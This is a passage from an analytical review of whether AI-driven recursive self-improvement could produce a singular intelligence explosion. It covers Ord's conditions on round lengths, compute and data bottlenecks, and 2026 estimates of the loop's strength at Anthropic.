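With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 0.5 while people do everything, and it passes 1 when AI does 71% of the work. With β at 0.9, r would pass 1 only if AI did 129% of the work, which is impossible. So gradual automation can produce a threshold, but only if λ is greater than β, and the threshold need not come when AI first beats the best human researcher.

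*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches a similar condition without assuming that the two kinds of labour are interchangeable. It adds the strengths of two feedback loops, one in which past ideas affect the search for new ones and another in which better AI helps with the search. Growth speeds up by itself if the sum is above 1. The paper rejects Good's inference because full automation doesn't guarantee a sum that high.

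### Between exponential and infinite

In the equation dA/dt = k · A^r, all growth faster than an exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a result of the formula chosen, and nothing obliges AI research to follow a fixed power of A. Suppose instead that

dA/dt = k · A · log A

The percentage growth rate is now k · log A. It keeps rising, but each tenfold increase in ability adds the same amount to it. If A starts at 10 and k is 1 a year, ability passes 500 after one year, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three. Successive doublings take roughly 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 of a year, and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so ability is not infinite at any finite time.

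| Speed of improvement is proportional to | Ability grows like | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | an exponential | No |
| A · log A | an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A · (log A)² | e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes, at t* |
| A^1.2 | 1/(t*−t)^5 | Yes, at t* |
| A² | 1/(t*−t) | Yes, at t* |

Moravec had found the same boundary in 2003. Multiplying A by a logarithm gave what he called a vastly fast double exponential, and squaring the logarithm restored the singularity.

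Ord thinks that growth of the A · log A kind could happen if having more colleagues made each researcher slightly more productive, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil used a similar argument in 2003 about the value of a network to each of its users. But Ord concedes that even mild diminishing returns would slow growth below this range. He considers this kind of growth a minor point on its own, but much more important once the model includes the time each round takes.

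### The time each round takes

The growth equation assumes that each improvement feeds back into research instantly. Ord compares this with a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker, where the howl seems to rise smoothly. If the microphone were 30 metres away, the howl would rise in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. In AI research the steps can last months or years.

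Let A_n be ability after n rounds, and let each round add an amount that depends on the ability already reached:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Each round adds a finite amount, so ability is finite after any finite number of rounds. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum length, only a finite number fit before any given date. Singular growth is then impossible, however steeply f rises.

In the worked example with r = 1.2, suppose AI improves only once every half-year. Ability after three years is then 25 instead of 220, partly because gains no longer compound within a round. Ability is about 720 after five years, by which time it has already reached infinity in the original equation, and about 7,900 after six. Growth is still faster than exponential, since each round multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last, but ability no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

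*The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that in the Jones model, ability never becomes infinite in finite time if improvements reach the research workforce only after a fixed delay, however short. The proof doesn't cover systems that also have some instantaneous feedback. Even with a delay, growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and a λ/β of about 1.39, the logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every six months. Ability that has reached 100 would be around 10,000 six months later and around 100 million six months after that.

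#### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

So singular growth requires the generation time, the time taken by one round of the loop, to shrink towards zero. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) contains an early model of this kind, which Ord simplifies. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years and the researchers responsible are AIs running on those computers. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point computing speed in the model has doubled infinitely many times.

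Solomonoff's own version starts with human computer scientists and adds AI ones as money allows. Let c be the size of the whole research community, with the human part counted as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

dc/dt = R · x and d(ln x)/dt = a · c

where R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. The constant a is 0.173 a year, which makes the price of computing halve every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the equations gives

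dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

For large c, this is growth with r = 2. The time to reach infinity is roughly four and a half years if R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys AI labour equal to that of the whole human community. It is roughly 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes it only about five times as long.

Solomonoff warned that infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. For the 11-year case, he claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in that time. The equation reaches hundredfold growth about six weeks before it reaches infinity, so his more modest forecast has almost the same date as the forecast of infinite growth. Both forecasts rest on the assumption that researchers working ten times as fast would produce better chips ten times as fast, although new chips also need factories.

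#### Ord's theorem

Ord turns this into an exact condition. Let T_n be the length of the nth round. Ability becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, both of these are true:

1. The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
2. The gains in ability from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Growth is singular only if ability rises without limit and the rounds take a finite total time. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A, where A is the ability at the start of the round. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, just over two years in, it has more than 600 digits. But the times 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have no finite total, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to ability. The times add up to about 101 years and the gains have no limit, so this growth is singular. Yet after thirteen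 years and more than half a million rounds, ability has risen by only about 14.

The theorem therefore classifies the shape of growth but is little help in judging how dangerous a takeoff would be in its first few years. It does show that singular growth depends mainly on shortening the rounds, since even small and shrinking gains are enough if the rounds shorten quickly.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds, for an agent rewriting the software around it, to decades, for developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines. An agent can rewrite that software thousands of times a day, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most significant slow process.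 Developers can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though nobody knows how much it can be improved this way.

If no round can take less than three months, the doublings in Solomonoff's series take two years, one year, six months, three months, three months and so on. From then on, ability multiplies by 16 every year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

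### The phases of a realistic explosion

If rounds shorten and then stop shortening, an explosion has phases. In Ord's version, human researchers first produce exponential progress. AI then takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, ability nears a ceiling and levels off. That ceiling might be far below the limits of intelligence, for instance if the best possible neural network is much worse than the best possible design.

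Suppose every round of improvement makes AI 50% better. The first round takes eighteen months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of three months. The rounds reach that minimum after about twelve and a half years, by which time ability has grown about a thousandfold and its growth rate has risen from 31% a year to about 400%. A singular growth curve would fit those years almost perfectly and reach infinity two and a half years later. Because the rounds can't get any shorter, ability instead grows 58-fold in that time, at a constant rate.

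The analyst would have described the past correctly and would be right that enormous growth was coming, but would be wrong to assume that the rounds could keep getting shorter. Equal percentage gains per round are also an assumption. If the gains shrank too, growth might never speed up.

### What counts as ability

The equation requires a number for ability, and there is no agreed way to measure it. If one measure of AI grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and neither is obviously the right scale. Chess ratings have this problem. So whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the choice of measure.

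Singular growth depends less on the choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that grows without limit as the quantity does. Ord regards this as good news for anyone testing for a singularity, since a measure and its logarithm give the same answer.

However, some measures can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. Suppose an AI fails 10% of the tasks in a set, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. It averages 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months the average is infinite. This growth is an exact hyperbola with r = 2, even though the AI's score has only risen steadily from 90% to 100%. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning that it results from the way people measure.

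He thinks the evaluation group METR's time horizon is partly like this. The horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of tasks METR tests, but it might still learn slowly or lack originality. Efficiency has a similar weakness, because unlimited computing power might not help today's systems much with work that can't be graded automatically.

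### Why data cannot settle it

Whether growth is singular depends on how AI research behaves at every level of ability. Any record covers only part of that range, and research could speed up or slow down beyond it. Ord accepts that measuring an r above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion, but says it can't confirm one without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Measuring an r below 1 can't rule one out either.

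Kremer read the long record of economic history as one self-accelerating process. Hanson instead fitted two million years of world output with three eras of exponential growth, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. According to Sandberg, this fitted the data better than a hyperbola. On Hanson's account, the growth rate was constant within each era and jumped between eras, so the acceleration Kremer saw came from a few transitions.

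A measured acceleration may also be temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes "growth spurts", in which AI is good at improving one part of the work and poor at improving another. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI keeps halving the computing power that one step needs but can't improve the other. The total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56, but never below 50, so training becomes at most twice as efficient, however fast it improved at first.

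Even a perfectly informed observer might not detect acceleration until shortly before the singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* tests how soon someone could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In its main example, ability starts out doubling about every four and a half months, r is about 1.39, and improvements arrive at random. The observer sees every improvement and knows both the starting pace and how sharply the pace would rise in an explosion. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer can decide after 130 improvements, which takes about seven months and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles ability, the observer needs nine improvements, which takes more than seventeen months on average and leaves less than two months.

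These figures illustrate a simplified model and are not forecasts. They suggest that a developer who releases frequent small improvements gives outsiders much more warning than one who makes rare large leaps. Real observers would need longer in both cases because they don't know the starting pace or r.

### Common errors

Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continues, it rises about 310-fold in a year. This growth is faster than exponential, but Ord shows that the measure never becomes infinite, because its doubling times don't shorten quickly enough.

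Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. Suppose every round takes a year, and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from twelve months to six, three and one and a half, and would eventually fall to seconds. But each round still takes a year, so there is no singularity. Governments would also have a year between one system and the next, which the doubling time alone would not show.

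The date from the equation is also uncertain, though people quote it as a single prediction. In the main example of *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the smooth equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months. When progress instead comes in random steps that each double ability, the middle 90% of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months. If r is itself uncertain and might be barely above 1, the average wait is infinite, even counting only the cases in which an explosion is certain. Values of r only slightly above 1 give waits of centuries, and they are just common enough to make the average infinite.

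AI progress could be hard to manage even without singular growth. If AI made research ten times as fast and the feedback went no further, the growth curve would keep its old shape and meet none of this section's conditions for an explosion, but society would still have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

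## What could slow or stop the loop

A loop with strong returns can still run short of something AI doesn't supply. Chan and colleagues name four frictions. One of them, diminishing returns, is already part of the returns parameter r. The others are tasks that resist automation, limits on computing power and data, and processes that take time.

### Tasks AI cannot yet do

By the formula from the last-gear argument, research goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast when AI does a share s of it instantly, so it goes five times as fast when AI does 80%. While the share stays at 80%, a better AI can't speed research up further, because the remaining 20% already takes up all the time. Ten years at that speed would still produce as much research as fifty years at the original pace.

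The formula assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. Often, plenty of one thing partly makes up for a shortage of another, as when a team runs many cheap experiments because nobody is sure which one matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when proportions are fixed and rises as tasks become easier to swap. With unlimited AI labour, the greatest possible speed-up is

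[1 / (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0, this reduces to the simple formula. At σ = 0.61, the paper's central value, the limit is about 62 times when AI can do 80% of the tasks and over 130,000 times when it can do 99%. So the same leftover tasks could limit progress tightly or hardly at all, depending on σ. The value 0.61 comes from a model of automation in the wider economy, so it is weak evidence about AI research.

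For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks and also get cheaper to run. If it only learns new tasks, a company has to spread the same chips over more work. The paper simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible values for its inputs. Both kinds of progress were fast enough to sustain acceleration in 49% of them. In 37%, only the fall in the cost of AI labour was too slow, and in 7%, only the spread to new tasks was. The paper warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, and its model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training.

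AI researchers often expect choosing what to work on to be among the hardest tasks to automate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

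Twenty of the 25 people interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out research from having good research ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Some called the missing skill creativity or research taste. Two thought AI would have no trouble producing ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student's reason was that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical.

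Interviewees named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected it to require conceptual breakthroughs. These interviews aren't a reliable measure of what researchers as a whole believe, because Field and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and workshops on related subjects, and someone who didn't mention computing power may still think it matters. The interviews also took place before 2026, so they don't reflect that year's developments in AI.

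### Computing power for experiments

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI could do every research task, efficiency gains at the current pace would make the automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. Their estimate is based on the price of running language models. The price of reaching a fixed standard, such as GPT-4's score on a mathematics test, has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the standard. At those rates, a hundredfold fall takes between about eight and 25 months.

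Part of the fall in the price of GPT-4-level answers came from better chips, and that part wouldn't continue if the stock of chips were fixed. The same money also now buys more work at GPT-4's level, but that work is of limited use if the research needs a more capable model.

The workforce would also need chips to test its ideas. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as gas can replace coal in generating electricity. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like vans and drivers. A delivery company with ten vans gains almost nothing from an eleventh driver. In AI research, careful thought can replace some experiments, since a good researcher designs better tests and stops the hopeless ones early. But if every idea needs a large trial, a million researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

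Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through this with a standard formula from economics:

speed of research = [½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here C is computing power and L is research labour, and both start at 1. The symbol σ is now the elasticity of substitution between them. They are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. In the table, computing power stays fixed while labour increases.

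| σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Greatest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

The research group Epoch AI has argued that an explosion driven by software alone would soon end, based on an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing. At that value, research on the same chips could never go more than about six times as fast as it does now.

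#### Measuring the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour in AI research itself. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily substitute computing power for researchers should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, so they could estimate the elasticity from the size of the response. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes.

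However, AI models have grown so fast that the same computing power is now enough for far fewer experiments on models close in size to the latest ones. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from 0, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

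The data don't settle which version is right, and both estimates are shaky. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant in the estimate that depends on that number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't distort the estimate, but one that changed over time would. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

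Scarce chips can also end acceleration without capping speed. If σ is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu show that growth accelerates only if λ (the return to extra research effort) times labour's weight in the formula exceeds β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find). With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, labour's weight would have to be more than 71%. It is 50% in the table, so even in the bottom row AI progress would slow down from the start.

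#### Smaller experiments and better researchers

Forethought replies that researchers need experiments, and that each experiment takes less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability. A sceptic can answer that the largest models grow with the same efficiency gains, so the number of tests near the frontier stays the same. Forethought points out that this number fell over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

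That is good evidence that frontier experiments were not the main limit in those years, but weaker evidence about a future with abundant AI labour. Researchers may have been the scarce input over the past decade. If automation made research labour abundant, a shortage of frontier experiments could start to limit progress.

Two other replies are stronger. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, and nobody knows whether the same formula holds when labour grows a millionfold. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. Forethought reports a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Some of that gain would need no extra chips, because a better researcher gets more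 out of each experiment.

Forethought concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Across that range, a hundredfold workforce speeds up research by 6 to 10 times, so the exact value matters little, but it matters a great deal for a millionfold workforce. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but small tests may be a poor guide to what works as models keep growing.

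### Data, training time and physical tests

Developers have trained their models largely on text from the internet. According to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of this text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics, programming and much of AI research, a model can instead generate its own attempts and learn from those that pass an automatic check. In biology, the equivalent check may be an experiment that takes months.

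Forethought argues that data won't stop a software explosion, because software progress, by definition, means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data. But part of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from better data, which people had to collect or pay for. If so, a forecast that extends the past trend also depends on a supply of new data.

Long training runs set a minimum time for each generation. More efficient training doesn't necessarily shorten it. If efficiency doubles, a model that took three months to train last year now takes six weeks, but a company that wants a better model may train a larger one for the full three months.

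Physical tests mostly slow down what AI can do for the rest of the world. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which people have to manufacture, distribute and inject however quickly an AI designs them. These delays would not stop an AI from improving its own software, so software could advance much faster than medicine and industry.

### Growth spurts and narrow skills

In the growth spurts described earlier, AI keeps improving one of two necessary steps in training and can't improve the other. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, the overall efficiency A in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* follows

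1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When the two steps are equally efficient, a 1% improvement in one raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once the improving step is nine times as efficient as the other, the same 1% improvement adds only 0.1%. The loop can therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration at the start and fail it later, even though AI is as good as ever at improving its step.

A spurt can also end because a step has little room left to improve. If the code that runs a model's calculations already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, perfect code would only double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot. The paper predicts that AI will help most with work that is cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. Early gains from AI may therefore be a poor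 guide to later ones.

How far a spurt goes depends on the size of the part AI can't improve. If that part uses only 1% of the computing power instead of half, training can become a hundred times as efficient before the spurt stalls. A stalled spurt can also restart if AI later learns to improve that part.

Acceleration might also stay within a narrow set of skills. The loop needs AI to be good at finding better algorithms, a skill the same paper separates from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Ordinary growth in model size might make AI better than people at improving algorithms, but not at jobs for which good training data are scarce. AI would then improve ever faster at programming, and perhaps at mathematics, while its usefulness elsewhere rose slowly.

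Forethought doubts that the benefits would stay so narrow. An AI working inside a data centre might invent an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and that algorithm would very likely help with real-world tasks too. This is plausible for an advance in learning, but it doesn't apply to a change that only makes existing models cheaper to run. A narrow acceleration would therefore spread only if it produced advances in learning.

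### When revenue buys more chips

Most of the limits so far assume a fixed stock of chips. Every ceiling in the table of research speeds rises in proportion to computing power, so twice as many chips would allow research to go twice as fast. AI companies can buy more chips with the money they earn from AI, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* observes that this loop is already running inside individual companies.

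Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, describe the same loop for the whole economy. AI does some of the work in every industry, the extra output pays for more computing power, and the new chips run more AI workers and train better ones. Growth becomes explosive if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. In their model, this happens once AI has taken over only 13% of tasks, if the share is the same in every industry. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate would already have doubled. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished less in chip research.

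The 13% figure leaves out bottlenecks because it is based on the assumption that plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work. Without that assumption, each additional AI worker adds less and less, an effect that Davidson and colleagues call "endogenous dampening". They find that AI can overcome this effect if it takes over new tasks fast enough. An economy only just past the threshold might still take many decades to change dramatically. In another of their simulations, which also leaves out bottlenecks, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years.

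Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress at about 50% for better software by itself, about 65% for better chip designs, and about 80% for making more chips. The loops most likely to keep going therefore need factories, which take years to build. Revenue from AI makes eventual acceleration more likely, but it does little to raise the chance of a takeoff within weeks.

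### Late brakes, and how to detect one

AI could still improve enormously before any limit stops the loop. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that, without new hardware, better software will have the same effect within a single year as 100,000 times more computing power for training. That estimate already allows for computing bottlenecks. If research could never exceed 32 times today's speed, a singularity would be impossible, but a laboratory working at that limit would still complete almost three years of today's research every month.

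Different causes of a slowdown in AI progress should leave different signs. If hard-to-automate tasks are the problem, AI will do a larger share of the work without much more research getting finished, and projects will pile up waiting for human decisions. If data is the problem, AI should keep improving in fields where results can be checked automatically and stall in the others. If training time is the problem, the time between one model and the next won't shrink, however much of the research AI does.

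The most useful sign of whether experiments will limit the loop is how companies divide their research budgets as AI labour gets cheaper. If labour and computing power are complements, a growing share will go to chips for experiments, because the extra AI researchers will need more of them. If they are substitutes, a growing share will go to running AI researchers. Outsiders can't make this comparison at present. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report it. Studying public products may not make up for the missing data. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use.

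An experiment could answer the question more directly, and Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. A company could, for instance, give some teams ten times as much AI labour, others ten times as many chips, and others both. If extra labour alone hardly speeds teams up, but labour and chips together speed them up a great deal, computing power is already limiting progress.

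## How strong the loop has been measured to be

Until a company runs such a trial, researchers have to estimate the strength of the loop from whatever figures exist. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors split it into three factors. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

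Each factor is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the product of the factors is 0.5, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads, through better AI and more research, to a further gain of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, and the total never exceeds 2%. If the product is above 1, each follow-on gain is larger than the one before. The product is AI research's closest equivalent to the multiplication factor k in Fermi's pile, with a 1% gain in efficiency counting as one event.

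### The three factors

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when efficiency grows steadily. Cunningham's team puts the growth in efficiency at threefold a year. Staff numbers at frontier companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the team assumes that effort also tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

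They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with more computing power score higher, by about 7 points for each tripling. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed should help as much as doubling the computing power, so they use the same figure for efficiency gains.

The response of research effort to AI ability is the hardest factor to measure. Cunningham's team found almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to accelerate itself. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer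 model had made its research 15% more productive.

The 15% is easier to understand over a whole year. Companies have been tripling their research effort each year, and efficiency has tripled in return, which adds about 7 ECI points. For progress to continue at the same pace without more staff or chips, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

### Where the 9% comes from

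The paper then makes a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% a point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, so the loop would not sustain itself. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

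The fourfold gain is the weakest number in this calculation. It comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, and the company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. The poll asked about Claude Mythos Preview, but the calculation uses a different model's score. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if labour had literally sped up fourfold, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, with no AI. Redwood considers that very unlikely. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would cut the 9% to about 4%.

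Experiments would be better than polls, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) paid 57 software developers $50 an hour to do tasks with and without AI, and found that the results were unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. If developers don't submit the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured gain will be too small. Some developers reported very large gains, but METR's earlier study showed that developers' own estimates can be badly wrong.

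Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that researchers' output at Anthropic has probably more than doubled. He starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but every standard economic model he tried still implied that output had more than doubled. For example, if coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

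#### People are only part of the effort

Even if the fourfold figure were accurate, it would overstate the strength of the loop, because research effort includes chips for experiments as well as people. Cunningham's team cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, making every researcher four times as productive raises effort by about 59%, not 300%. The gain per ECI point then drops from 9% to 3%, and the product of the three factors falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

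The paper's other estimate of this factor starts from company spending. An extra ECI point appears to be worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. How much those copies help depends on the weight of AI labour in research, which equals AI labour's share of the research budget if companies spend their money sensibly. If a point is worth 30% more copies, the loop would sustain itself only if companies spent more than half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. If it is worth 15%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

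The real share is secret, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In November it said its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year, which is a lot even compared with a senior researcher's pay. But if experiments still take most of the budget, the share could be well under half.

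#### The average may hide a rise

The 9% is an average over more than a year of progress, and Cunningham's team thinks the gain per point has been rising. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points made researchers only 20% more productive, and the last 8 supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The gain per point over the last 8 would then be about 15%, enough to reach the threshold, though the average over all 16 would still be 9%. The gain that matters for the future is the one from the latest model to the next, so a company that measured only the total since 2025 could cross the threshold without noticing.

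Estimates of algorithmic progress differ too. The table changes only that input and leaves research effort tripling every year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Gain needed per ECI point | Product if the real gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that covers every stage of training, and using it reverses the result. But it is hard to reconcile with the other inputs. Tenfold growth in efficiency would by itself add about 15 ECI points a year, whereas Anthropic's models gained only 16 points in well over a year, and some of that gain presumably came from more computing power. On balance, these figures suggest that the loop's strength was still below 1 in the first half of 2026, but not by a reliable margin.

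### Why other estimates disagree

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam concluded on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The numbers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply that it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

Most of a gap that size could come from different assumptions about how much AI raises researchers' productivity. If labour has a weight of one third, the loop falls short by a factor of about 5 when AI makes researchers four times as productive, and by a factor of about 11 when it makes them only twice as productive. Naam's range is therefore roughly what the same equation gives with chips included in research effort and the staff poll discounted. This means his range describes the present better than the headline comparison of 9% with 15%.

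It is a much worse guide to what would happen if AI did all the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied that case for Forethought in 2025. They asked whether r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, would be above 1. Like earlier studies of software, theirs found that progress would not keep accelerating on a fixed supply of human researchers. But once AI supplies the labour, the workforce grows in step with efficiency, as in the growth equation. If computing power for experiments isn't a limit, the second and third factors multiply to 1, leaving only the return to research.

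That return is the quantity Eth and Davidson call r, and Cunningham's team puts it at 1, exactly on the border. The growth rates in the table give values from 0.8 to 2.1. So even if the present loop is five times too weak, automation could make it strong enough without any change in how hard ideas are to find. Naam's figure rules out a later explosion only if AI won't take over the remaining work or if something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, holds the loop down.

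### What METR found inside Anthropic

All these estimates rely on public figures, but METR saw private ones at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, as well as data on computing power and headcount.

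In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

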